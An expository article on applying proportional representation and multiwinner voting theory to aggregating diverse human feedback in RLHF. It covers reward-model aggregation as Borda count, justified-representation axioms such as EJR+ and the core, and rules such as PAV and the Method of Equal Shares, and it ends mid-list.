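# Proportional representation and committee selection for aggregating many people's values in AI systems

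## How many people's judgements become one preference

Proportional representation is the principle that a group of voters who want the same thing should get a share of the seats that matches its share of the votes. Many countries, especially in Europe, elect their parliaments this way. Since about 2015, researchers in computational social choice, the part of computer science that studies voting procedures, have been working out what the principle requires when people vote for individual candidates rather than parties. Some of them now want to apply it to AI systems, which companies train on the judgements of many people. These people disagree, and the usual training method has no way to represent their disagreement.

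### From comparisons to a trained model

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard version, which starts with a language model that can already continue text and imitate good answers, and then proceeds in three steps.

1. Raters compare answers. A rater reads a prompt and two possible answers and picks the better one. Developers collect these pairwise comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.
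2. Developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives each possible answer to a prompt a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))). Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a coin flip; a lead of one point means that a wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.
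3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, that is, the probabilities with which the model gives one answer or another. The aim is a high average reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number τ, for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, training tends to find and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so the problem described next also applies to it.

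The formula in step 2 uses the same r for every rater. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters firmly prefer an answer without emojis and 40 firmly prefer the same answer with them. The best-fitting scores put the plain answer ahead by log(60/40), about 0.4. But 100 identical people who each lean slightly towards the plain answer, and pick it 60% of the time, would produce the same scores, so the scores can't be used to distinguish a divided group from one whose members all have the same weak preference. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* when they object that RLHF treats human variation as noise instead of signal.

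A common refinement multiplies the score gap by a reliability number for each rater. This doesn't help here because there is still only one r, so a rater who consistently likes emojis is treated as unreliable.

Raters often disagree. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) quotes an earlier survey of RLHF's problems by Casper and colleagues, which puts agreement among raters, and between raters and researchers, at 63% to 77%. Some of the disagreement is presumably due to carelessness, but an agreement rate alone can't show how much.

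### The election inside the reward model

Pooling many people's comparisons and fitting one score to them amounts to holding an election in which the raters are voters and the possible answers are candidates. The Borda count is a voting rule that combines voters' rankings, meaning their full orders of preference. A candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it, and the highest total wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry fit on pooled comparisons puts the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

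The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the wins the model predicts for an answer, added up over all its opponents, must equal its actual wins. Otherwise, a small change in the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score means more predicted wins against every opponent, so an answer with a higher score must also have more actual wins in total, which is what the Borda count measures.

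The result assumes unlimited data and that every pair is compared equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) gives its own version of the proof and warns that the equivalence may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. The theorem will therefore hold only approximately for real data sets.

One well-known fault of the Borda rule is that it can reject a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends this criticism to RLHF. Suppose 60 voters rank A first, B second and C third, while 40 rank B first, C second and A third. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But Borda gives two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third, so B wins with 140 points to A's 120 and C's 40.

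Another fault is that training counts each comparison once, however much the person cares about the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the others, the information may determine whether they can afford college. Because the high-income users are the majority, training discourages the chatbot from mentioning the grant, even though mentioning it would do more good in total.

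That case is invented, but the same paper also reports a test on real comparisons, half of which raters had judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Reward models fitted to each half and to the full set scored pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to trick a model into harmful output). The model fitted to the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model fitted to the harmlessness half and 25.1% for the model fitted to everything. The conflict was between two sets of instructions, so the result is indirect evidence about conflicts between groups of people. It does show that fitting one model to judgements made by two standards can produce a compromise that nobody chose.

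### Sixty against forty, on every prompt

A toy example from Peters shows how this affects a minority. In it, 60% of raters strongly dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, and each of 100 prompts has a plain answer and an answer with emojis. The plain answer wins every prompt by 60 to 40, so a policy that only maximises the resulting reward never uses an emoji.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two answers with almost equal support. They show that, without the penalty term, the policy always gives the answer with majority support, however small the majority. A small shift in support across the halfway point therefore switches the policy entirely to the other answer.

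If the penalty term is included and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the formula for the optimal policy in Liu and colleagues makes the ratio of plain answers to emoji answers 1.5 raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1 that is 60 to 40, which happens to be exactly proportional. At τ = 0.1 it is about 58 to 1. So the minority's share depends on a setting meant to keep training stable, and it would be odd to rely on that for fairness.

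An obvious response is to pick a better voting rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers already combine preferences in an opaque way and should do it deliberately. In one of their proposals, each member of a jury ranks the possible answers to the same prompt, a voting rule merges these rankings into one, and the reward model trains on the merged ranking.

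The choice of voting rule can determine which option wins. In one example, 23 voters rank three options: 4 voters rank them ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which uses head-to-head majorities and drops the narrowest one if they form a cycle, puts B first.

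But as Peters points out, none of this helps the people who like emojis. With only two answers to rank, all three rules reduce to a majority vote. The jury splits 60 to 40 on each of the 100 prompts, so the merged ranking puts the plain answer first every time. In one respect this leaves the minority worse off than pooling the comparisons did, because pooling preserved the margin as the score gap of 0.4. The merged rankings all favor the plain answer, so the reward model trains on data that looks unanimous.

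Conitzer and colleagues also sketch a variant that predicts a numerical rating for each member of a representative sample and merges the ratings. It still handles each prompt separately, so the outcome is the same if the two camps care equally. The plain answer is defensible on any single prompt. The complaint is that the same people lose every time, and no better method of deciding prompts one at a time will fix that.

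Peters proposes keeping track of each rater's judgements across prompts, so that losing on some prompts gives a rater more influence on later ones. If 40% of raters want emojis, we would then expect emojis on about 40% of prompts. Every rater would get the answer they prefer on some prompts, but raters would get it less often in total. With 100 raters and 100 prompts, majority rule gives raters their preferred answer 6,000 times, while a 60–40 division of the prompts does so only 5,200 times. The method also suits only some disagreements. If 40% of raters are wrong about a fact, nobody wants the wrong answer on 40% of prompts. Peters notes that raters' judgements mix questions of quality with questions of taste and value, and he leaves open what proportionality should mean for the mixture.

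### Choosing several winners

Researchers call the wider aim pluralistic alignment, which means training or using AI so that reasonable disagreement among people isn't averaged away. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe it as making disagreement part of the target. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms. In Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window (the range of politically acceptable opinion), a model lays out the whole range of reasonable answers. In steerable pluralism, it answers faithfully from whichever perspective a user specifies. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. These definitions describe how the finished model should behave, but not how to turn conflicting judgements into something a developer can use. Elections with several winners can help with that step.

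In such an election, voters choose from a pool of candidates to fill a fixed number of seats, k. The winners form a committee, or slate, and the procedure that turns votes into a committee is called a multiwinner voting rule. Voters may submit rankings, as above, but much of the theory uses simpler approval votes, in which a voter marks each candidate as acceptable or not, without ranking them.

Whether a committee is good depends on its purpose. A jury drawing up a prize shortlist wants the best candidates, each judged on individual merit. A planner choosing hospital sites wants variety, since most people would like one hospital near their home and care much less about a second. A parliament should mirror the electorate. *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2017) uses one small election to show how far these aims diverge. The election has 100 voters and three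 seats. Sixty-six voters approve candidates a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e.

| Aim | Committee | Total approvals | Voters with at least one approved member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidates | a, b, c | 198 | 66 |
| Proportional representation | a, b, d | 165 | 99 |
| Most varied | a, d, e | 100 | 100 |

The first committee has the strongest candidates and leaves 34 people without a representative. The last one represents everyone, but it gives a single voter as many seats as a group of 66. The middle one is close to proportional, since the three groups' sizes entitle them to 1.98, 0.99 and 0.03 seats. Choosing the most popular answer to each prompt in turn, as in the emoji example, takes the same approach as the top row.

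The last two columns of the table show the usual measures of the first and third aims, as *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) explains. Theorists typically define proportionality as a condition that a committee either meets or fails, rather than as a score, and that condition has to be defined carefully.

The aims are also harder to separate than the example suggests. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) sorts voting rules by the three aims but acknowledges that the sorting is subjective. The Chamberlin–Courant rule, which maximises the last column, has been classed as both a diversity rule and a proportional one. *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* (2024) found that the committees selected by proportional rules fell between those selected by Chamberlin–Courant and those selected by plain approval counting, often nearer to the latter. In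 practice, a proportional committee is a compromise between popularity and coverage, and a large majority still gets most of the seats.

Before anyone can judge whether a committee is proportional, they need to know what the candidates and seats are, which is clear for a parliament but not for an AI system. Conitzer and colleagues touch on several possibilities. A multiwinner rule could pick three answers to a contested question, and the model could list them in one reply. The people affected by a system could elect a representative assembly to give the feedback. The winners could also be the written principles in a model's constitution, or several AI systems, each built for a different group. Peters instead treats a long run of decisions as the thing to share out. The choice matters because a model can show a reader three answers side by side but cannot both comply with a request and refuse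 it.

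## What it means for a committee to represent people proportionally

When people vote for parties, proportionality is mostly a matter of arithmetic and rounding, but approval votes for individual candidates have no party labels. If one person approves candidates 1 and 2, another 2 and 3, and a third 3 and 1, it isn't obvious which of these voters form a group, or how many seats that group could fairly claim. Theorists have proposed several conditions for proportionality, which differ in which groups may object to a committee and what counts as a good answer to the objection.

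One small election shows how most of them work. A hundred people choose five principles for an AI model from a pool of twelve.

- Sixty people approve A1 to A5, which all ask for frank answers.
- Twenty approve B1 to B3, which concern privacy, and D.
- Twenty approve C1 to C3, which concern the protection of children, and D.

Principle D forbids the model from asking children for personal details, so both of the smaller groups approve of it. The quota, the number of voters who can claim one seat, is 100/5 = 20. Each A principle gets 60 approvals, D gets 40 and every other principle gets 20. Choosing the five principles with the most approvals therefore fills every seat with A1 to A5, leaving 40 voters without any principle they approve of.

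Let n be the number of voters, k the number of seats, q = n/k the quota, and W the committee. For a voter i and a set X of candidates, u(i, X) is the number of candidates in X that i approves. For a group S of voters, all(S) is the set of candidates that every member approves, and any(S) is the set that at least one member approves.

### One seat for a quota of voters

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed the weakest of the conditions, justified representation (JR). If at least a quota of voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters must approve somebody on the committee.

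**JR:** if |S| ≥ q and |all(S)| ≥ 1, then u(i, W) ≥ 1 for some i in S.

The committee A1 to A5 fails because the twenty privacy voters make up a full quota and all approve B1, yet none of them approves any member of the committee.

JR requires only one satisfied member in each group that has a claim to a seat because, as Aziz and colleagues point out, satisfying every member can be impossible. Suppose there are twelve voters, three seats and candidates a, b, c and d. For each candidate, two voters approve that candidate alone. The other four voters approve a and b, b and c, c and d, and d and a, respectively. Every candidate then has four supporters, which is exactly the quota, but satisfying all the voters would take four seats. The committee a, b, c satisfies JR because it leaves out only the two voters who approve d alone, and two voters are too few to claim a seat. In general, JR allows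 some voters to have no approved candidate on the committee, but never a full quota of voters who agree on a candidate.

JR is easy to meet, though. In the example, the committee A1, B1, B2, B3 and C1 meets it because everyone approves at least one winner, even though sixty people get one seat and twenty people get three.

### Groups that can claim several seats

To rule that out, larger groups must be entitled to more representation. A group is ℓ-cohesive if it contains at least ℓ quotas of voters and there are at least ℓ candidates whom all its members approve. The sixty A voters are 3-cohesive because they fill three quotas and agree on five candidates. The forty voters who like D fill two quotas but agree on only one candidate, so they are only 1-cohesive.

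Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires that, for every ℓ-cohesive group, the committee contain ℓ candidates who each have at least one supporter in the group. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that at least one group member approve ℓ winners.

**PJR:** if |S| ≥ ℓq and |all(S)| ≥ ℓ, then |W ∩ any(S)| ≥ ℓ, for every ℓ.

**EJR:** if |S| ≥ ℓq and |all(S)| ≥ ℓ, then u(i, W) ≥ ℓ for some i in S, for every ℓ.

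With ℓ = 1, PJR and EJR both reduce to JR, which is clear for PJR from the parallel definitions in *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018). EJR implies PJR because if one member of S approves ℓ winners, all ℓ are in any(S). The committee A1, B1, B2, B3, C1 fails both because the A voters can claim three seats but have only one.

PJR and EJR differ only when people in a group vote differently. Suppose now that all hundred people approve A1 to A5, and that each of five blocs of twenty also approves its own candidate, one of P1 to P5. The committee P1 to P5 meets PJR, because any forty people come from at least two blocs and so approve at least two winners between them, any sixty approve at least three, and so on. But each person approves only one winner, whereas electing A1 to A5 would have given everyone five. The committee fails EJR, which requires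 that in a group of a hundred people who agree on five candidates, at least one person approves five winners.

EJR guarantees more than one satisfied person in a large group, because it also applies to every part of that group. Suppose sixty people agree on three candidates, and EJR gives one of them at least three approved winners. Without that person, 59 remain, which is still more than two quotas of twenty, so one of them has at least two approved winners. Repeating this step until fewer than forty remain accounts for 21 people, and continuing until fewer than twenty remain adds another 20 who each have at least one. So at least 41 of the 60 approve at least one winner, and the group averages at least slightly more than one approved winner per person, though this is well short of three each.

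EJR can also leave some voters without a representative even when another committee would represent everyone. Aziz and colleagues give an example with eight voters and four seats, so the quota is two. Voters 1 to 4 each approve one candidate, c1 to c4 in order. Voters 5 to 8 approve the same four candidates in the same order, and all four also approve a and b. Electing c1 to c4 gives everyone a representative but violates EJR, because voters 5 to 8 fill two quotas, agree on two candidates and have only one winner each. Any committee that includes a or b must drop one of c1 to c4, which leaves one of the first four voters without a representative. A developer who thinks everyone should see at least one principle they accept, whenever that is possible, has a reason to prefer PJR, which allows electing c1 to c4.

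### One missing candidate

Now consider the committee A1, A2, A3, B1 and C1 in the original election. It meets EJR, because the A voters have three winners and the other two groups have one each. But replacing B1 with D would give the child-protection voters a second approved principle and leave no one worse off, since the privacy voters would still have one and the A voters three. EJR allows the committee without D because the forty people who want D agree on only that candidate, so they have a claim as a group to only one seat.

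Brill and Peters (2023), in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, found a way to catch such cases. (This is Jannik Peters, not the Dominik Peters of the emoji example.) They noticed that existing proofs that certain voting rules meet EJR never use the assumption that a group agrees on ℓ candidates. The proofs need only one losing candidate whom the whole group approves. Dropping the unused assumption gives a stricter condition, EJR+.

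A committee W satisfies EJR+ if, for every positive integer ℓ, whenever a group of at least ℓq people all approve some candidate outside W, at least one of them approves at least ℓ members of W. Here q is the number of people entitled to one seat.

The committee A1, A2, A3, B1, C1 fails EJR+ because the forty supporters of D fill two quotas, D has no seat, and none of the forty approves two winners. EJR+ implies EJR. If a committee fails EJR, some ℓ-cohesive group has no member who approves ℓ winners. At least one of the ℓ candidates they agree on must then have lost, so the group also has an objection under EJR+.

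The stricter condition is also much easier to check. The check counts, for each losing candidate and each ℓ from 1 to k, the supporters who approve fewer than ℓ winners, and the committee fails if any count is at least ℓq. The example needs 35 such counts, for seven losers and five values of ℓ. Checking PJR or EJR is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large election, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) treats this as a serious drawback of EJR, since it stops researchers from measuring how often a voting rule breaks the condition on real data, and builds on EJR+ instead. If a company published its ballots and its chosen principles, the difference in difficulty would determine whether outsiders could confirm its claim of proportionality.

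### The core

The conditions so far all start from something a group agrees on, while the core, which Aziz and colleagues borrowed from cooperative game theory, starts from what a group could do if it left. A group is entitled to one seat for each full quota of voters it contains. It blocks the committee W if there is another set of candidates T, with no more candidates than the group is entitled to, such that every member approves more candidates in T than in W. The core consists of the committees that no group can block. Peters (2025) writes this as a single inequality in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*.

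**Core:** for every non-empty set T of candidates, the number of voters i with u(i, T) > u(i, W) is less than q|T|.

EJR rules out only objections in which every objecting voter approves all the candidates in T, so every committee in the core meets EJR.

A committee can meet EJR, and even EJR+, without being in the core. Aziz and colleagues give an example with twenty voters and ten seats, so the quota is two. Three voters approve x1 and y, three approve x1 and z, and fourteen approve x2 to x10. The committee x1 to x10 meets EJR because the first six voters agree only on x1, who already has a seat. It also meets EJR+ because the three supporters of y make up one and a half quotas, which entitles them to only one approved winner, and they already have x1. The same is true of the three supporters of z. But the six voters together make up three quotas, enough for three seats, and electing x1,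 y and z would give each of them two approved winners instead of one. The committee is therefore outside the core, and these six voters, 30% of the total, have only a tenth of the seats. Replacing x9 and x10 with y and z moves the committee into the core.

A committee can be in the core and still violate EJR+. The committee A1, A2, A3, B1, C1 is in the core, even though it wastefully leaves out D. Under the core, a group can object only if every member would gain, and the privacy voters gain nothing from having D in place of B1. Giving all forty supporters of D a second approved principle would take three seats, for D, one B principle and one C principle, but forty people are entitled to only two. Brill and Peters show the same thing with two voters and two seats: one voter approves c1 and c2, the other approves c1 and c3, and the committee c2, c3 is in the core although both voters approve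 c1.

EJR+ implies EJR, which implies PJR, which implies JR. The core also implies EJR, but neither the core nor EJR+ implies the other. In *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) define a stronger condition, core+, that implies both the core and EJR+. It allows objections in which voters take part fractionally and the proposed set contains fractions of candidates. They prove that a committee meeting core+ always exists, which settled the long-standing question of whether the core could be empty by showing that it never is.

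### How much choice the conditions leave

Five principles from a pool of twelve make 792 possible committees, few enough to count how many meet each condition.

| Condition | Who can object | Committees that pass, out of 792 |
|---|---|---|
| JR | A quota of voters who agree on a candidate and approve no winner | 660 |
| PJR | ℓ quotas who agree on ℓ candidates and between them approve fewer than ℓ winners | 155 |
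| EJR | ℓ quotas who agree on ℓ candidates, none of whom approves ℓ winners | 155 |
| EJR+ | ℓ quotas who agree on a losing candidate, none of whom approves ℓ winners | 65 |
| Core | Voters who can afford a set T and all approve more of T than of the committee | 155 |

A committee drawn at random would meet JR five times in six, EJR about one time in five and EJR+ about one time in twelve. Brill and Peters tried the same test on much larger artificial elections, with 100 voters, 50 candidates and ten seats. They generated ballots from four statistical models, sampled 400 elections for each combination of settings, and drew one random committee for each election. For many settings, PJR and EJR were easy to meet by chance, while EJR+ was almost always much harder to meet. Synthetic ballots may not resemble real ones, but the result suggests that a developer who announces that a set of principles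 satisfies EJR may have shown very little, if most sets would have satisfied it.

EJR+ still leaves a real choice among 65 committees. All of them contain D. Five add four A principles, and the other sixty add three A principles and one from B or C. For example, "four A's and D" and "three A's, D and B1" both satisfy EJR+ and are both in the core, but the 60% of voters who support the A principles get 80% of the seats under the first and exactly 60% under the second.

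The forty might complain that they are two fifths of the electorate but have only one seat in five on the first committee. They agree on only one principle, D, and it has already won. No other candidate has more than twenty supporters among them, and each of those twenty already approves a winner. A group that agrees on only one candidate can therefore claim only one seat, however large it is. The two groups could claim more seats if they had nothing in common. Without D on the ballot, each would need its own seat, leaving at most three for the A voters. This is because the conditions depend on how many winners each voter approves, and one seat for D gives both groups what two separate seats would have given them.

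Whether that is the right way to count depends on how one views the committee. Someone who thinks of the five principles as a shared resource will probably say it is, since "four A's and D" collects 280 approvals and "three A's, D and B1" only 240. Someone who thinks of seats as power will want the forty to have two of them. The conditions are compatible with both views, so the choice depends on the voting rule.

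Rounding can also leave seats undetermined. Suppose instead that 39 people vote for one list of principles, 39 for a second and 22 for a third, with no overlap. Each list has at least one quota but less than two, so the conditions guarantee each list one seat and don't determine who gets the other two. The Droop quota, n/(k+1), is smaller, at about 16.7 here. It entitles the lists to two, two and one, which fills all five seats. Aziz and colleagues use n/k for readability but say their proofs also work with the Droop quota.

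### Groups that nobody has to name

None of the definitions requires a list of groups. S can be any set of voters, and the ballots determine which sets have a claim to representation. The organisers of the example election therefore don't need to know that a privacy group exists or who belongs to it. Its members may differ in age and region and may never have met. Peters describes the goal of proportional representation without parties as roughly equal influence for each voter.

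Demographic quotas instead start from categories chosen in advance, such as sex, age or region, and reserve places for each. This is a sensible way to recruit a panel, but it doesn't determine what the panel chooses. People in the same category often disagree with each other and agree with people outside it. Suppose women make up half of each of the three opinion groups, and so fifty of the hundred voters. The panel is balanced by sex, but counting approvals still elects A1 to A5. Letting the women fill some of the seats wouldn't help, because thirty of the fifty are A voters, so counting only the women's approvals also favours the A principles.

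But demographic quotas can protect people whom these conditions miss. The conditions protect only people who vote, so if recruitment misses rural voters, a committee can be perfectly proportional and still ignore them. The protection they give also depends only on a group's size. Fifteen disabled voters who all approve the same principle on accessibility fall short of the twenty they need to claim a seat, whatever the history behind their request. Enlarging the committee to seven seats would lower that threshold to about 14.3 and give them a claim, but a reserved seat would protect them at any size. The two methods can be combined, with demographic balance used mainly to decide who votes and proportionality to choose the principles.

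### Shared concerns without a shared candidate

In these definitions, a group is "cohesive" if its members' ballots overlap, whether or not they think alike. The privacy voters and the child-protection voters may support D for unrelated reasons and dislike each other's other principles, but they still count as agreeing under JR. Conversely, people who share a concern may cast ballots that don't overlap at all.

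An early concern was that a group that falls just short of a condition's definition of cohesive gets no protection from it. Brill and Peters quote Nicolaus Tideman, who raised this problem with an older condition for ranked votes. If members of a coalition rank one stray candidate too high, he wrote, their "nearly solid support for the coalition counts for nothing". Brill and Peters also cite experiments by Bredereck and colleagues in which large cohesive groups were uncommon. In such elections, a condition that protects only cohesive groups has little effect.

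EJR+ helps because a group needs only one shared candidate to object, but theorists still disagree about how much agreement a group should need. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) studies a weaker variant, difference-EJR+, which applies only to groups whose members approve exactly the same losing candidates. The forty supporters of D would not qualify, because half of them also approve B2 and the other half approve C2. When voters divide into parties with identical ballots, the variant and EJR+ are equivalent, so the dispute concerns only groups that agree in part.

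The core can help some groups whose members want different things, like the supporters of y and z above, but it doesn't help people whose votes scatter completely. Suppose the two smaller groups in the running example are replaced by forty people who all care about privacy but split evenly among four differently worded privacy principles, with ten people approving each. The committee A1 to A5 then meets all five conditions in the table, even though forty per cent of the voters share a concern and get no seat. No wording has the twenty supporters needed for one seat, and any two wordings together have only twenty supporters, when two seats would require forty.

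If the same forty people had approved all four wordings, they would have been 2-cohesive and could have claimed two seats. The result therefore depends on the ballot instructions and on whether near-duplicates are merged before the vote. Written principles are more prone to this problem than parliamentary candidates because people can phrase the same idea in many ways.

Adding a candidate to the pool can also shift seats. Suppose the original election had a second principle, E, that both smaller groups like as much as D. The forty people in those groups fill two quotas and now agree on two candidates, so EJR requires at least one of them to approve of two winners, and "four A's and D" fails. Whoever writes the list of candidates has moved a seat from the majority to the minority, even though the voters and their opinions are the same.

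## Voting rules that meet these conditions

Anyone can use the conditions to check a committee, but the organisers still have to find one to check. A computer can try all 792 ways of choosing five principles out of twelve. Choosing twenty out of two hundred gives more than 10^27 possible committees, so the organisers need a voting rule that leads to a good one without trying them all. Two of the rules below date from the 1890s, one from 2020 and one from September 2026.

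| Rule | Strictest conditions it always meets | What it can violate | Finding a committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAV | EJR+ | The core, from eight seats up | Hard for the best committee, fast for one that meets EJR+ |
| Sequential Phragmén | PJR | EJR and the core | Fast |
| Method of Equal Shares | EJR+ | The core | Fast, but can leave seats empty |
| Harmonic entropy rule | Core+, and so both EJR+ and the core | None of the conditions defined so far | Hard for the best committee, fast for one that meets core+ |

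"Fast" means polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the election. "Hard" means NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large election.

### PAV

The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed proportional approval voting (PAV) in 1895. Each voter gives a committee 1 point for the first member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the committee with the most points wins. In the running example, sixty people approve A1 to A5, twenty approve B1 to B3 and D, and twenty approve C1 to C3 and D.

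| Committee | Points from the sixty | Points from the forty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A5 | 137 | 0 | 137 |
| A1, A2, A3, B1, C1 | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Three A's, D and B1 | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| Four A's and D | 125 | 40 | 165 |

PAV elects four A principles and D. Once three A principles and D are elected, a fourth A principle adds 15 points (a quarter of a point from each of 60 people), while B1 adds only 10 (half a point from each of 20).

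The fractions make the rule proportional. Suppose a committee violates EJR+, so that at least ℓq people support some losing candidate and each of them approves at most ℓ−1 winners. Adding that candidate as an extra member gives each of these people at least 1/ℓ of a point, so the score rises by at least q. One of the k+1 members must then be removed. If a voter approves u of them, removing any one of those u would lose 1/u of a point, so the possible losses add up to 1 for that voter and to at most n over all voters. Removing some member therefore loses at most n/(k+1) points, which is less than q = n/k. In the example, the swap gains at least 20 points and loses at most 16.7, so PAV can't have chosen the original committee.

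The argument uses only single swaps, so a computer can find a committee that meets EJR+ without finding the one with the most points, a problem Peters notes is NP-hard. It can start from any committee and keep making swaps that raise the score by a worthwhile amount until none remain. Filling the seats one at a time, each time taking the candidate who adds the most points, works in the example, but Becker and colleagues list this sequential version of PAV as failing even JR in some elections.

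### Sequential Phragmén

The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén published his method in 1894. It is easiest to understand in terms of money. Every voter earns one unit of money per unit of time, and a seat costs q units, here 20. As soon as a candidate's supporters together hold 20 units, they buy that candidate a seat and their balances drop to zero.

The sixty A voters reach 20 first, at time 1/3, and buy A1. The forty supporters of D buy it at time 1/2. The A voters have been saving again since 1/3, and they buy A2 at 2/3, A3 at 1 and A4 at 4/3, which fills the fifth seat. The privacy voters could not have bought B1 until time 3/2, just a sixth of a time unit later. So this rule also elects four A's and D.

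Phragmén's rule meets PJR, again because of how voters earn and spend money. Take a group of at least ℓq voters who agree on ℓ candidates, and suppose that fewer than ℓ winners have any supporter in the group. Then at least one of the shared candidates lost. The election can't end before time 1, since the k seats cost as much as all the voters together earn by then. By time 1 the group has earned at least enough for ℓ seats and paid for at most ℓ−1, so it could have bought the shared candidate that lost, which is a contradiction.

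The rule doesn't always meet EJR. Peters gives an example in which three voters fill six seats from three lists of candidates, each long enough to fill every seat. The first voter approves lists a and b, the second b and c, and the third a and c. Every purchase after the first is a tie, and some ways of breaking these ties make the rule alternate between a and b and never elect anyone from c. The second and third voters then have three winners each. They are two thirds of the electorate and both approve all of list c, so EJR requires at least one of them to have four.

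### The Method of Equal Shares

Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron proposed the Method of Equal Shares in 2020. Peters reports that several cities in Poland, Switzerland and the Netherlands now use it for participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend public money.

Here voters get all their money at the start, one unit each, and a seat again costs q. The supporters of a candidate split the price equally, except that anyone who can't afford a full share pays whatever they have left. In each round the rule elects the candidate whose supporters' full share is lowest.

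In the example, an A principle costs each A voter 1/3 of a unit, D costs each of its supporters 1/2, and a B or C principle would cost each supporter a full unit. The rule first selects A1, A2 and A3, which uses up the A voters' budgets, and then selects D. The other forty people still have half a unit each, or 20 in total, which is the price of a seat. But the privacy voters and the child-protection voters hold 10 each, and D was the only principle both groups supported, so the method stops with one seat empty.

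EJR+ also determines only these four candidates, so any other candidate from the pool can take the remaining seat. Brill and Peters's greedy justified candidate rule searches directly for EJR+ objections and elects the candidate named in the strongest one. It stops after electing the same four.

The organisers therefore need a completion step. One option is to raise everyone's budget equally until another principle becomes affordable. A4 needs an extra 1/3 per person and B1 an extra 1/2, so A4 wins and the result is again four A's and D. Another option is to give the seat to a principle whose supporters have the most unspent money, in which case a B or C principle wins. The choice between these options decides whether the sixty get 80% of the seats or 60%, so an organisation that uses Equal Shares should announce its completion step before the vote.

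The argument that Equal Shares meets EJR+ resembles the one for PAV. Suppose ℓq people support a losing candidate and each approves fewer than ℓ winners. As long as none of them has paid more than 1/ℓ for any winner, each has at least 1/ℓ left, and together they have enough to buy a seat. The rule would have bought their candidate at 1/ℓ each before it bought any candidate that cost one of them more.

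### Why the core was out of reach

All three rules can elect committees outside the core. For Equal Shares, Peters gives an election with seven voters, seven seats and four long lists of candidates. One voter approves lists a and b, one approves a and c, one approves a and d, and the other four approve b, c and d. Lists b, c and d have five supporters each, so the rule may start with b. Its supporters then spend all their money on five candidates from b, and the remaining two voters buy two from a. Everyone except the first voter would prefer three candidates from c and three from d, and these six voters are entitled to six of the seven seats.

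PAV does better. Peters proved that its committee is always in the core when there are at most seven seats, and that with eight seats at least one of its top-scoring committees is. Many real committees are this small, and he recommends PAV for them. Becker and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong with eight seats, using four voters and therefore a quota of 1/2.

- Voters 1 and 2 both approve x1 and x2. Voter 1 also approves y, and voter 2 also approves z.
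- Voters 3 and 4 both approve w1 to w6.

One of PAV's top committees is x1, x2 and all six w's. Voters 1 and 2 are half the electorate, so they are entitled to four seats, and x1, x2, y and z would give each of them three approved winners instead of two. PAV's score depends only on how many winners each voter approves. It counts two winners for each of voters 1 and 2, but doesn't reflect that they share the same two winners and so take up only two seats between them.

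Changing the fractions won't solve this, because every rule that depends only on the number of approved winners per voter fails the core in some election. Peters cites a proof of this from the same 2020 work that introduced Equal Shares. A rule that always satisfies the core would also have to take account of which voters share which winners.

### Payments as a certificate

Core+ differs from the core in allowing fractional objections, which voters can join with part of their weight. For example, the committee A1, A2, A3, B1, C1 is in the core but leaves out D. If each of D's forty supporters joins an objection with half their weight, together they count as twenty voters, enough to claim a seat for D. Each half-weight supporter counts as having half a winner now and would normally need half a winner more, for a total of one. D provides exactly that, so the committee fails core+.

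Becker and colleagues prove that a committee meets core+ exactly when voters can divide their money so that four conditions hold. Here p(i, c) is the amount voter i pays to an approved winner c, and r(i) is the reserve that i keeps.

- **P1:** each voter has one unit, so r(i) plus all of i's payments equals 1.
- **P2:** no voter pays more to any winner than they keep, so r(i) ≥ p(i, c).
- **P3:** for every losing candidate, the reserves of its supporters add up to less than q.
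- **P4:** no winner collects more than q.

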